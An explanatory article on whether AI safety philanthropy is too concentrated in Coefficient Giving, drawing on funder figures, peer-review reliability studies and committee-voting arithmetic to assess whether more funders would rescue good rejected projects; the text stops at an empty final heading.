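# Distributed versus centralised funding for AI safety

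## What does it mean for AI safety funding to be centralised or distributed?

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and training that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Many of the people and organisations in it depend on philanthropy, and most of the philanthropic money has passed through one organisation, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025). Loosely, funding is centralised when a few people or organisations hold the money or decide where it goes, and distributed when many do. But "centralised" covers at least three arrangements, and an argument against one may not apply to the others. They are easiest to see by following a single request for money.

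### From application to decision

A researcher who wants $150,000 to spend a year working on methods for catching deception in language models needs a funder, the person or body whose money will pay her. She will mostly deal with a grantmaker, the person or team that decides, or recommends, where a funder's money goes. A rich individual who reviews proposals personally is both funder and grantmaker. In the largest operation in the field, different organisations fill the two roles.

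The money there comes mainly from Good Ventures, the foundation that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, started in 2011 to give away most of their wealth. In *Our Story*, Moskovitz and Tuna say it has given more than $5 billion so far, to causes ranging from malaria to AI. The foundation has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Its grants are chosen by Coefficient Giving, which grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell. The donors are not fully separate from Coefficient Giving, though. According to its *Our Structure*, Tuna chairs the board of the company that employs the grant investigators, and Moskovitz holds another of the board's four seats.

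Coefficient finds most of its grantees itself, but the researcher could also apply through one of its open calls. Under the standard procedure described in Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, an investigator studies the proposal for one to three months, which takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time. The investigator then writes up the case for senior staff, who usually decide within a week or two. The organisation that pays the grant, which may be Good Ventures or an intermediary such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, then does the legal checks. These checks rarely stop a grant. More than 99.5% of the grants that senior staff approved were paid, and most of the exceptions were grants that the grantees had asked to cancel or postpone.

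Coefficient Giving has since shortened its approval process. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that a typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the investigator, so two people usually decide whether a researcher gets funded. In one example it gives, Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute.

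They ask whether her project clears the funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which a grantmaker will approve a grant. A project that would do some good can still fall below the bar, because the same money could go to something better. The bar also changes over time. Thomas Larsen evaluated grants for EA Funds, a group of pooled charitable funds. In 2023 he wrote in *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)* that the bar had risen over the previous year and now excluded projects he was confident would do good.

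Suppose the bar is 10 units of good per dollar and the researcher's project would deliver 12, but the investigator estimates 8 and turns it down. This is a false negative, a project worth funding that the grantmaker rejected. A false positive is a project that got money but turned out to be useless or harmful, such as one that the investigator estimated at 11 but that achieved nothing. Grantmakers see at least some of their false positives, because they can watch funded projects fail, but they rarely find out what a rejected project would have done.

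If a colleague had read the researcher's proposal, or the same investigator had read it on another day, the estimate might have been 13. This variation between judgements of the same application, which its merit does not explain, is called evaluation noise, and extra readers help to reduce it. But a whole office can also share a blind spot. If everyone at Coefficient wrongly believed that work on deception was useless, ten readers would reject her proposal as surely as one, and extra readers would help only if they came with different assumptions.

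Most grant applications are rejected. The Long-Term Future Fund, for years a main source of small grants in the field, received 878 applications between March 2022 and March 2023 and funded 263 of them, or 30%, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. Nobody knows how many of the other 615 should have been funded.

### Money, decisions and dependence

A rejected researcher can try someone else, provided there is someone else to try. Whether there is depends on what exactly has become concentrated.

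Funding may be centralised in the sense that most of the money comes from one source. If Moskovitz and Tuna lost their fortune or their interest in AI, having many wise advisers would not protect the funding. Alexander Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reported that Coefficient, which he runs, directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, with over $200 million of it from donors other than Good Ventures. Roughly four-fifths of the money therefore came from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.

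Decisions about what to fund may be centralised instead. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a platform where donors choose which publicly posted proposals to fund, counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI-focused grantmaking teams, who expect to commit around a billion dollars in 2026. If more donors give through such a team, it has more money to grant, but the researcher's proposal doesn't get another opinion.

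Funding can also be concentrated at the level of grantees, when each depends on a single funder. This could happen even in a field with ten equally rich funders, if no two of them supported the same organisation. Any organisation could then close if its funder turned it down. A field with one very large funder could avoid this problem if that funder never paid more than a third of any organisation's budget and others covered the rest. Concentration risk is the harm a field or grantee suffers if a funder it depends on fails, leaves or makes a mistake, so it has to be checked for each grantee as well as for the whole field.

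Money, decisions and dependence are often concentrated together, but one can be centralised while another is distributed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), for example, gets its money from very few people but has several dozen people judging grants. It started in 2019 with one funder, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and left the recommendations to part-time outside evaluators. Twelve evaluators worked on its main round of 2026, when Moskovitz joined as a second funder and covered $29 million of the $63 million they recommended. About 40 more people each have a budget of $400,000 to $500,000 from which they approve quicker grants.

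At Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation, by contrast, many donors rely on one team's judgement. Astralis has a staff of 12 and pools money from "well over a dozen donors across several countries", none of them dominant. Longview advises major philanthropists and moves most of its money by recommending grants to them. A researcher who fails to convince one of these teams may lose access to most of the donors behind it. Coefficient has been moving in the same direction. When it changed its name, it turned its programme areas into funds that outside donors can join (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It also lets donors choose from menus of grants, particularly in areas where it thinks a wider range of funders matters.

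BlueDot Impact is harder to classify. It trains people for careers in AI safety, and in 2026 it began making grants at scale. It picks its own grantees, so it can fund someone Coefficient has rejected, but at least $25.6 million of the $71 million it has raised came from Coefficient.

### The 2023 exchange

*Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)* reprints part of a 2023 Facebook argument over centralised and distributed funding. Kat Woods of Nonlinear, an AI safety organisation that was about to send applications to a network of more than 50 funders, wrote that evaluation is noisy and even the best funders err, so a rejected applicant should keep asking until a handful say yes. Claire Zabel, then a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, replied that a substantial fraction of rejected applications seem harmful, not just weak, and that an applicant who asks enough funders will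 eventually find one to pay for a harmful project, a pattern known as the unilateralist's curse.

Both arguments concern who decides, and neither depends much on how many donors supply the money. Fifty reviewers advising a single donor could provide the second opinions that Woods wanted. Zabel's worry would apply to those reviewers if each could approve a grant alone, but less so if they had to agree.

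### How concentrated is the field?

The table gives the figures, in millions of dollars, from the bulletin's 1 November 2026 edition. Manifund calls every organisation on the list a funder, although several are strictly grantmakers that give out other people's money. The last column shows whose money they distribute.

| Organisation | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Mainly Good Ventures |
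| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Its own, from a stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Philanthropists it advises |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Does not seek donations |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | More than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Tallinn; also Moskovitz from 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Several donors |
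| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Coefficient Giving and others |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 | Jan Beckers, a German investor |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Donors on its platform |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the Long-Term Future Fund) | 1.2 | 4 | Seed grant and public donations |
| Sum | 566.2 | 1,852 | |

Coefficient's share of funding is about 72% for 2025 ($409 million of $566.2 million) and about 54% for 2026 ($1,000 million of $1,852 million). Its giving more than doubles between the two years, while everyone else's rises more than fivefold, from $157 million to $852 million.

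That drop from 72% to 54% is partly a forecast, because four organisations (the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis) account for $650 million of the $852 million, and their figures are targets or estimates. The OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but it had not published a list of them by 1 November. Longview's $200 million figure comes from a recruitment page it has since taken down. Macroscopic plans to give "up to $100m" across all its focus areas, which include animal welfare. If the four gave only half of the amounts in the table, Coefficient's share for 2026 would be about 65%.

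The 2025 figure is also incomplete. Astralis has no entry for that year, though it gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Counting $30 million towards 2025 would lower Coefficient's share to 69%. Some money is also counted twice, because one organisation's grant can be another's income. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund's platform, close to a third of the money that passed through the platform that year. Manifund does not expect such double counting to change the overall picture much, which seems right given the size of Coefficient's row.

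Government and company spending is a larger omission. The sums exclude public programmes, such as AI Forge, which the US agencies DARPA and the NSF run for university research, as well as AI companies' spending on their own safety teams. They also exclude Nvidia's promise of $250 million worth of computing power over five years for research in Britain. The 72% and the 54% are shares of listed philanthropic giving, and Coefficient's share of all AI safety spending must be smaller.

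The percentages measure how much money one grantmaker directs, not how much Moskovitz and Tuna give. Coefficient's row may include other donors' money, while Moskovitz's $29 million for SFF is counted in SFF's row. Another $5 million or so was due to go to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new scheme with many evaluators.

The amount open to general applications may matter more to the rejected researcher. The table's source lists only six of the 13 organisations as open to such applications: SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, the GTR fund, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund. Together they expect to give $142 million in 2026, less than 8% of the total. The rest mostly look for grantees themselves or issue calls on set themes, as Coefficient does for training programmes and for founders of new organisations. EA Funds argued that early-stage work needs many more funders and evaluators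 when it announced the smallest of the six in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*.

### Why Coefficient's own figure is lower

Coefficient Giving puts its 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $351 million, up from $168 million in 2024. The bulletin's figure is $409 million. Much of the difference comes from what each count includes.

Manifund added up two public lists of grants: $324.3 million from Coefficient Giving's Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85.0 million from its Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund. The second fund covers work outside Coefficient's dedicated AI and biosecurity funds. Coefficient's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* lists academic research on catastrophic risks as part of the fund's remit, along with support for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited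 resources. Counting all $85 million as AI safety funding therefore overstates the total, but excluding all of it would understate it. Coefficient split its capacity-building programme, which has always included work on AI, between the two funds, as the forum post *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* explains.

The public lists are also incomplete, which pushes the count the other way. Grants typically appear within a few months, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, but some are held until the grantee announces them, and publication can in rare cases put a grantee at risk. Months after the announcement that Coefficient had given $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, Manifund could not find the money in the 2026 records. Listed totals also change. The opportunities fund's total for 2025 fell from $97.0 million to $85.0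 million in the two weeks before 1 October 2026, apparently because Coefficient had re-dated or reclassified some grants. Unlisted grants, together with AI fieldbuilding grants on the opportunities fund's list, would explain why Coefficient reports $351 million when the public list for its whole AI fund totals only $324.3 million.

If the table used $351 million instead of $409 million, Coefficient's share for 2025 would fall from 72% to 69%. Also adding $30 million for Astralis would lower it to about 65%.

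## How far do expert reviewers agree about which research to fund?

Kat Woods advised rejected applicants to keep asking, and assumed that another competent judge would often decide differently. Science agencies and academic conferences have tested that assumption since the 1970s by giving the same work to two sets of experts. The results mostly support it for proposals close to the funding bar, but much less for clearly weak ones.

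### Giving the same proposals to new reviewers

In the best-known test of whether reviewers agree, Jonathan Cole, Stephen Cole and Gary Simon took 150 proposals submitted to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the country's basic research. There were 50 each from chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. The NSF had funded half of the proposals and rejected the rest. New reviewers working under the National Academy of Sciences then scored them using the same postal procedure, with about four reviews per proposal in each round.

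Cole and his co-authors reported in *Science* in 1981 that a quarter of the proposals ranked in the top half of their field in one round and the bottom half in the other. Random rankings would have split half of them this way, so the result was midway between chance and perfect consistency. They concluded that a proposal's fate depended about half on the proposal and its applicant, and about half on which reviewers it happened to get.

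Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, welcomed the data but objected to the talk of reversals and luck. NSF officers don't decide by average score alone. They also read the reviewers' comments, and in economics they consulted a panel, which the experiment left out. Exactly half the proposals in the experiment were funded, but officers normally fund a different share. In 1975 they had funded 36 to 41% of new proposals in these fields.

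Harnad also argued that the count of reversals added no information beyond a simpler measure, the correlation between the two rounds' average scores, which was between 0.60 and 0.66. He seems to be right, and "half luck" describes the same result as those correlations. If scores follow a bell curve, correlations of that size would put 27 to 30% of proposals in the top half in one round and the bottom half in the other, close to the quarter that Cole's team found.

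Most later researchers report a reliability coefficient instead. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the proposals:

*reliability = variance between proposals ÷ (variance between proposals + variance from everything else)*

"Everything else" includes a reviewer's tastes, mood and misreadings. At a reliability of 1, all reviewers give a proposal the same score, while at 0, one reviewer's score doesn't help predict another's. The coefficient is also the expected correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same set of proposals.

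Cicchetti (1993), in *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions*, gives coefficients between 0.18 and 0.37 for a single review of the NSF proposals, depending on the field and the round of review. Suppose two reviewers whose scores correlate at 0.3 each pick the best 30% of a pile of proposals, which was the Long-Term Future Fund's acceptance rate. If their scores follow a bell curve, the second reviewer will pick about 43% of the first one's choices, compared with 30% if she chose at random. Averages of several reviews are more reliable, which is why Cole's two rounds could correlate at more than 0.6 when individual reviewers agreed so poorly.

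Recent estimates of reviewer agreement look much like earlier ones. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, gathered 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders between 2013 and 2024. The reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2017), in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, list several earlier values around 0.2, and one of 0.80 from a study that modelled more of the review process.

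Little of the disagreement arose because some reviewers were harsher than others. When Hesselberg and colleagues adjusted each score for how high or low its reviewer usually scored, disagreement fell by only about 1.5%. Most of it arose from how particular reviewers read particular applications, so a grantmaker could not remove much of it by teaching staff to use the same scale.

### Agreement near the funding bar

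The most discouraging result comes from a replication of grant review at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) followed the agency's procedure with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written critiques. However, Hamilton (2018) explains in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that the NIH had eventually funded all 25, some straight away and the others after revision, so the reviewers were trying to tell excellent proposals from good ones.

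Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, analysed a larger experiment in which 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, giving about 26 reviews per proposal. The average of three reviews, the usual number at the NIH, had a reliability of 0.2, which implies about 0.08 for one review. The sample was similarly restricted, because all 48 projects had eventually won funding, although for half of them the scientists saw an earlier version that the NIH had turned down.

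Estimates of reviewer agreement can depend on which applications are included. In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee analysed scores from three reviews of each of the 72 applications to one biomedical programme. Across all the applications, the reliability of a single review was 0.37. When they kept only the best-rated applications, the estimate fell and in several cases was exactly zero, although the reviewers and their scores were the same.

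The fall follows from how reliability is defined. Suppose the true values of proposals have a standard deviation of 2 units, and a reviewer's errors have a standard deviation of 3. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so reliability is 4 ÷ (4 + 9), or 0.31. If only the strongest proposals remain, and their true values have a standard deviation of 1, reliability drops to 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 0.10, even though the reviewers are just as accurate. The published figures follow this pattern.

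| Proposals | Range of quality | Reliability of one review | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 to the NSF | Half funded, half rejected | 0.18–0.37 | Cicchetti |
| 72 to a biomedical programme | All applications | 0.37 | Erosheva and colleagues |
| 24,690 to four Norwegian funders | Funded and rejected | 0.18–0.29 | Hesselberg and colleagues |
| 48 to the NIH | All eventually funded | About 0.08 (calculated from the figure for three reviews) | Forscher and colleagues |
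| 25 to the NIH | All eventually funded | 0 | Pier and colleagues |

The zero in the last row describes reviewers' ability to rank good proposals, so it does not prove that grant review is a lottery. Erosheva and colleagues urge caution even about this narrower reading, because reviewers who score on a scale meant for every possible application may not be trying to separate the best from the very good.

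For a grantmaker, though, the difficult decisions are about projects near the bar. The researcher from the previous section has a project that would deliver 12 units of good per dollar, when the bar is 10. If a reviewer's error has a standard deviation of 3, about a quarter of reviewers will put her project below the bar, and two reviewers will disagree about whether to fund it 38% of the time. They would disagree less than 1% of the time about a project worth 2 units per dollar, so a second opinion is far more valuable to her than to that project's applicant.

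Machine-learning researchers, whose work is closer to AI safety, have run the same kind of test at NeurIPS, one of their main conferences. In 2014 the programme chairs sent 170 of 1,678 submissions to two separate committees and accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, as they describe in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 10% of that year's submissions. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues estimated that about half the accepted papers would change if the conference repeated its review.

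At that level of agreement, two committees that each accepted 25 of the same 100 papers would both accept 12 or 13 and both reject about 62. Each would confirm only about half of the other's acceptances but about five in six of its rejections. Cicchetti found a similar gap among journal reviewers, who agreed on 44 to 66% of acceptances and 70 to 78% of rejections.

Reviewers agree more about which work to reject than which to accept, and much of this gap arises because most applications fail. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would still share 75% of their rejections and only 25% of their acceptances. Reviewers may also be better at spotting bad work than good work, but the gap alone doesn't show this.

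Scores can also be close together without being reliable. Of the four Norwegian funders, the Foundation Dam had the smallest average gap between reviewers and also the lowest reliability, because its applications all got similar scores. This may help explain an apparent exception to the general pattern. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found very high agreement among the experts who judge proposals to this European Union research scheme. They thought the generally high quality of submissions might be part of the reason.

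### Agreement that comes from shared bias

The discussion so far concerns only noise in reviewers' scores. A reliability coefficient cannot show whether reviewers share a blind spot, and it may even rise if they all mark down a good idea for the same bad reason.

Forscher and colleagues found that their reviewers agreed most about the "Investigator" criterion, which concerns the applicant. With three reviews, its reliability was around 0.3, higher than for any other criterion. The researchers suspected that reviewers were counting publications and past grants, which is easy to do consistently. This would produce agreement whether or not the counts had much to do with the merit of the new project.

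Discussion can bring reviewers on the same panel closer together without bringing different panels into agreement. Carnes and Pier's slides *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (2017) report reviewers' agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before their panels met. After the meetings, agreement was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels.

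This matters for an organisation in which colleagues discuss every grant. Their consensus is weak evidence that an outside team would reach the same conclusion after its own discussion. Counting supporters can also mislead, because five colleagues who back a grant after a meeting may have little more than one independent opinion between them.

Disagreement does not always mean bad judgement, either. Hesselberg and colleagues found, contrary to their prediction, that outside specialists chosen for their knowledge of an application's subject disagreed about 15% more than general panel members. The specialists may have known enough to see the disputed points, though they may also have received the hardest applications. Reviewers disagreed less when reviews demanded more time and responsibility, but only by about 6%.

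The Norwegian data complicate the argument that a few expert grantmakers choose better. Experts may well be more accurate than generalists, but the data give no reason to expect two experts to make the same choice.

### Do better scores lead to better results?

In 2015, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested whether reviewers' scores predict the results of research or are pure noise. They counted the publications, citations and patents that followed from 137,215 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. Each application had a percentile score that ranked it against others reviewed by the same committee, with lower scores being better.

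Among funded grants, a score that was worse by one standard deviation, about 10 points, predicted 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations. These estimates are based on comparisons within the same committee and year, and adjust for the applicant's publication record, past grants, experience and institution. The reviewers therefore apparently learned something from the proposals that they could not have learned from a CV.

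Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. A randomly chosen grant with above-median citations would have a better score than a randomly chosen grant with below-median citations about 54% of the time. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

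Fang and colleagues also suggested that some of the original correlation came from changes over time. Citations per paper had risen while the NIH had become stricter, so newer grants would tend to have both better scores and more citations. But Li and Agha compared grants within the same year and committee and still found a link between scores and citations. The restriction to the top 20% better explains the different conclusions.

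The two findings are compatible. Even in the restricted sample, each percentile point of advantage went with 9.6 more citations on average, so a 10-point advantage went with 96 more, about a third of the 291 citations earned by the average grant in Li and Agha's full sample. But the standard deviation of citations in the full sample was 574, far larger than that difference. An agency that makes thousands of grants therefore gains by following the scores, even though a 10-point gap between two applications is very weak evidence about which project will turn out better.

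### What nobody sees about rejected projects

Both analyses cover only applications that won money, so neither can count the good applications that reviewers rejected. If a grantmaker funds 30 of 100 applications and 20 of those projects succeed, its records would look the same whether the 70 it rejected included two good projects or forty. A high success rate might even mean that the grantmaker is rejecting too many risky but promising proposals.

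Adding rejected applicants to the data would be of limited help, because funding itself changes what researchers produce. Li and Agha left them out for this reason. A rejected project may fail because it had no money for salaries or a laboratory. In the NIH data, the closest group to rejected applicants is the grants that officials approved despite scores beyond the normal cut-off. According to a government audit cited by Fang and colleagues, these made up 13% of standard research grants from 2003 to 2007. But officials had some reason to fund those applications, and often gave them smaller budgets.

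Rejected conference papers are easier to track than rejected grant proposals, because the paper already exists and its authors can publish it elsewhere. The chairs of NeurIPS 2014 traced 680 of the papers they had rejected. Those with higher review scores tended to receive more citations, but scores and citations were unrelated among the accepted papers. This suggests that reviewers can tell poor work from decent work but struggle to rank the best, and it is stronger evidence for this than the agreement rates are. However, citations partly measure attention, and rejected papers miss the attention that a prestigious conference brings.

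A lottery would allow a fairer comparison. In a modified lottery, reviewers first remove the weak proposals, and a random draw decides which of the remaining ones get money. The winners and losers then differ only by chance, so following both groups for several years would show what the money achieved and what good applicants do without it. Because the draw ignores scores, the grantmaker could also check whether the proposals it would have ranked highest did any better than the rest.

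So far the main argument for lotteries has been that reviewers cannot rank the proposals left after weaker ones are screened out. Fang and colleagues propose that the NIH identify its top 20% and choose among them at random or by programme priorities, and *Research Funding*, an essay on the modified lottery, builds on the same analysis. Pier's team made a similar suggestion. Forscher and colleagues point to simulations in which random choice sped up discovery by funding projects that reviewers had overlooked. New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a lottery for its Explorer Grants. However, simulations depend on their assumptions, and we can't tell from one agency's use of a lottery whether it picks better projects.

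Judging by the NIH data, if the agency could fund only half of the top group, a project in the better half by citations would have a 58% chance of funding if selected by score and a 50% chance in a lottery. Giving up those eight percentage points might be worthwhile if it saved reviewers a great deal of time. It would be a bad choice for a grantmaker whose scores are more informative. A lottery also wouldn't correct first-stage errors that reviewers share, since a project they all wrongly consider weak would never enter the draw.

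### How much of this applies to AI safety?

None of these studies covers AI safety grants, and the figures that grantmakers usually publish show little about how far evaluators agree. The Long-Term Future Fund's acceptance rate, for example, doesn't show how often two evaluators would have disagreed about the same application. Estimating that disagreement across the field would require each evaluator's scores for both funded and rejected applications, recorded before the evaluators talked to each other. The Survival and Flourishing Fund collects separate valuations from its evaluators, so it has at least some of the necessary data.

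AI safety reviewers probably also disagree widely about projects near the funding bar. Reviewers in medicine, physics, economics and machine learning do, and AI safety has fewer settled standards than most of those fields. The exact reliability coefficients from those fields don't apply to AI safety, because they depend on how varied the applications are. If an open call attracts everything from excellent research to hopeless schemes, reviewers could agree fairly well overall while their decisions about the projects in the middle were close to arbitrary. If Claire Zabel is right that a substantial fraction of rejected applications look harmful, many rejections may have been easy decisions, and counting them all would exaggerate how much good work goes unfunded.

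The depth of review also differs. A Coefficient Giving investigator may spend weeks on one proposal and can question the applicant, while an NIH reviewer scores a written document. The closer review should reduce errors caused by misreading. In Norway, though, more thorough review reduced disagreement only slightly, and more reading won't settle whether a line of research is worth pursuing if experts dispute its premise.

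Familiarity with applicants is harder to assess because Forscher and colleagues worked with proposals in which invented names had replaced the applicants' real ones. An AI safety grantmaker often knows the applicant, or knows someone who has worked with her, and can learn useful things such as whether she finishes projects and listens to criticism.

A reviewer's closeness to an applicant or their work can distort the decision in either direction. Tamblyn and colleagues (2018) found that reviewers gave higher scores to proposals in which they had a conflict of interest. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) describes an experiment with hidden identities in which reviewers were harsher on applicants whose work was closer to their own. Knowing a reviewer may therefore help an applicant, while having similar research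 interests may hurt their chances.

In a small field, grantmakers at different organisations will also tend to ask the same few people for references. They may then agree more than NIH reviewers do, partly because they share the same good information and the same gossip. A newcomer whom none of those people know could face the same doubt from every funder, so four rejections would be weaker evidence against her proposal than they seem.

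The greatest difficulty is judging results. Citations are a crude measure of medical research, but at least they come from people other than the original reviewers. AI safety work is supposed to make a disaster less likely, and nobody can observe how much a particular grant changed those odds. Grantmakers can count papers, or the researchers who went on to jobs in the field, but a widely cited paper can make no difference to safety.

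So grantmakers fall back on expert opinion, often from people who share the assumptions behind the original grant. If a grantmaker funds a method because it believes the method will work, and later counts progress on that method as success, the review will confirm the decision even if the approach is a dead end. An organisation could have two investigators score the same 50 applications independently and get a first estimate of the noise in its scores within weeks, but a mistaken assumption that its reviewers share might go unnoticed for years.

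## Would more funders rescue good projects that one funder rejects?

Kat Woods's case for many funders rests partly on noise in grantmakers' judgments, which a single funder could reduce with more readers. In *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)* she also argued that grantmakers get too little feedback to learn from their mistakes. She said judging AI safety projects is like picking startups but harder, because Y Combinator, a startup investor, at least finds out years later whether its investments made money.

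She also expected funders to disagree even if they read applications more carefully, because they have different values and different ideas of how AI will develop. An applicant can benefit from that disagreement by applying to more funders.

### One application, fifty funders

Nonlinear tried to make it easier to apply to many funders at once. According to its *Apply to >30 AI safety funders in one application* (2023), applicants could submit a single form or paste in an application they had written for someone else. About 30 funders had joined by then, and the number later passed 50. Funders could look through a database for applications that matched their interests and contact applicants directly. Grants could range from a few thousand dollars to several million, and Nonlinear left every decision to the funders.

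The idea of sharing applications among funders came from an emergency fund that Nonlinear set up after FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had funded AI safety work, collapsed in November 2022. The fund was for people who had lost their grants. Nonlinear shared their applications with about 30 other donors, who investigated them together and gave roughly $500,000. Nonlinear thought sharing applications might have quadrupled the number of people funded and increased donations tenfold, but it did not explain how it reached either figure.

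It is much less clear what the 2023 network funded. A summary of Woods's talk at the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, describes the first round as successful and mentions plans for later rounds with matched donations, but doesn't give the number of grants or their total value. Someone asked under the original announcement whether the network would run again, and nobody replied. Nonlinear is not among the 13 organisations in Manifund's figures for 2026. These sources don't show whether the network rescued any good projects.

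Some commenters liked the plan but distrusted Nonlinear as its host, citing complaints about its management. Nonlinear disputed the complaints and pointed out that forum moderators had banned two users for posting under about eight fake accounts. Applicants still had to trust Nonlinear as the sole intermediary between them and the 50 funders, and one commenter still wanted a way for applicants to check that it could not influence who saw which application.

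### Any one funder, or two out of three?

The economists Sah and Stiglitz studied the general problem in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), which compares organisations whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In what they called a polyarchy, any one unit can approve a project, while in a hierarchy every level must approve it. A polyarchy therefore loses fewer good projects and a hierarchy accepts fewer bad ones, even if the people in both are equally skilled.

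Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees in which some chosen number of members must agree. If each of three funders independently approves a certain kind of project with probability *p*, the chance that it gets money is:

- *1 − (1 − p)³* if any one of them can approve it
- *3p²(1 − p) + p³* if two of the three must approve it
- *p³* if all three must approve it

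Suppose 100 applications arrive, 75 good and 25 harmful, and each funder approves 60% of the good ones and 10% of the harmful ones.

| Who must approve | Good projects funded | Harmful projects funded | Grants paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single funder | 45 | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| Any one of three | 70.2 | 6.8 | 77 |
| Two of three | 48.6 | 0.7 | 49.3 |
| All three | 16.2 | 0.03 | 16.2 |

With one funder, 30 good projects go without money. Adding two more funders, either of whom can say yes, would get about 25 of them funded. Woods's advice to keep asking relies on this arithmetic, which looks very favourable.

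How much extra funders help depends partly on how much damage harmful projects do. Sah and Stiglitz showed that a committee should require no more than a bare majority when the average project is worth funding and members reject good projects more often than they approve bad ones. Both conditions hold here if a harmful project does as much damage as a good project does good. But requiring approval from two of three funders, rather than any one, would fund 21.6 fewer good projects and about 6.1 fewer harmful ones. If money is unlimited, this is worthwhile only if a harmful project does more than about 3.6 times as much damage as a good one does good.

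Reviewing also takes time, which Sah and Stiglitz treated as central to the choice. If applicants approach the three funders in turn and stop at the first yes, the funders do about 185 reviews. A committee whose three members all read every application needs 300, but the extra reviews reduce the number of harmful projects funded from 6.8 to 0.7.

### More judges or more money?

The single funder in the table pays for 47.5 grants, while the three separate funders pay for 77. If all grants cost the same, the three funders need 62% more money. If the field can afford only 47.5 grants and draws them at random from the 77 projects that at least one funder approved, it will fund 43.3 good projects and 4.2 harmful ones. That is fewer good projects and more harmful ones than the single funder would fund.

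Later acceptances are weaker evidence of merit. About 5% of the projects that the first funder approves are harmful, compared with 11% of those that the second approves after the first rejects them, and 22% of those that only the third approves. A random draw gives all these projects the same chance, regardless of how many funders would have backed each one.

Real funders who were short of money would probably become stricter instead of drawing lots. If their scores for good and harmful projects follow bell curves of equal width, three stricter funders could make the same 47.5 grants, with 46.3 going to good projects and 1.2 to harmful ones. That is slightly better than the single funder's 45 and 2.5, provided the three coordinate to avoid funding the same project twice.

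A fair comparison should also give the single funder the larger budget. With enough money for 77 grants, it would lower its funding bar and, on the same assumption about scores, back 67.2 good projects and 9.8 harmful ones. Three funders with that budget would back 70.2 and 6.8. So of the 25 good projects that the extra funders seemed to rescue, about 22 are funded because of the extra money and only three because of the extra judges. The extra judges matter more for harmful projects, since they keep out three of the 9.8 that the single funder would back.

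This matters for the Nonlinear Network because Woods defended it partly by saying that its donors were giving anyway. If they would have given the same amount to AI safety without it, the network could offer them a better choice of projects but could not produce the large gain in the table. The gain could be much larger if the network persuaded them to give more, as Nonlinear believed its emergency fund had done. Without figures for the 2023 round, outsiders can't tell whether the network increased their giving.

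### When funders make the same mistakes

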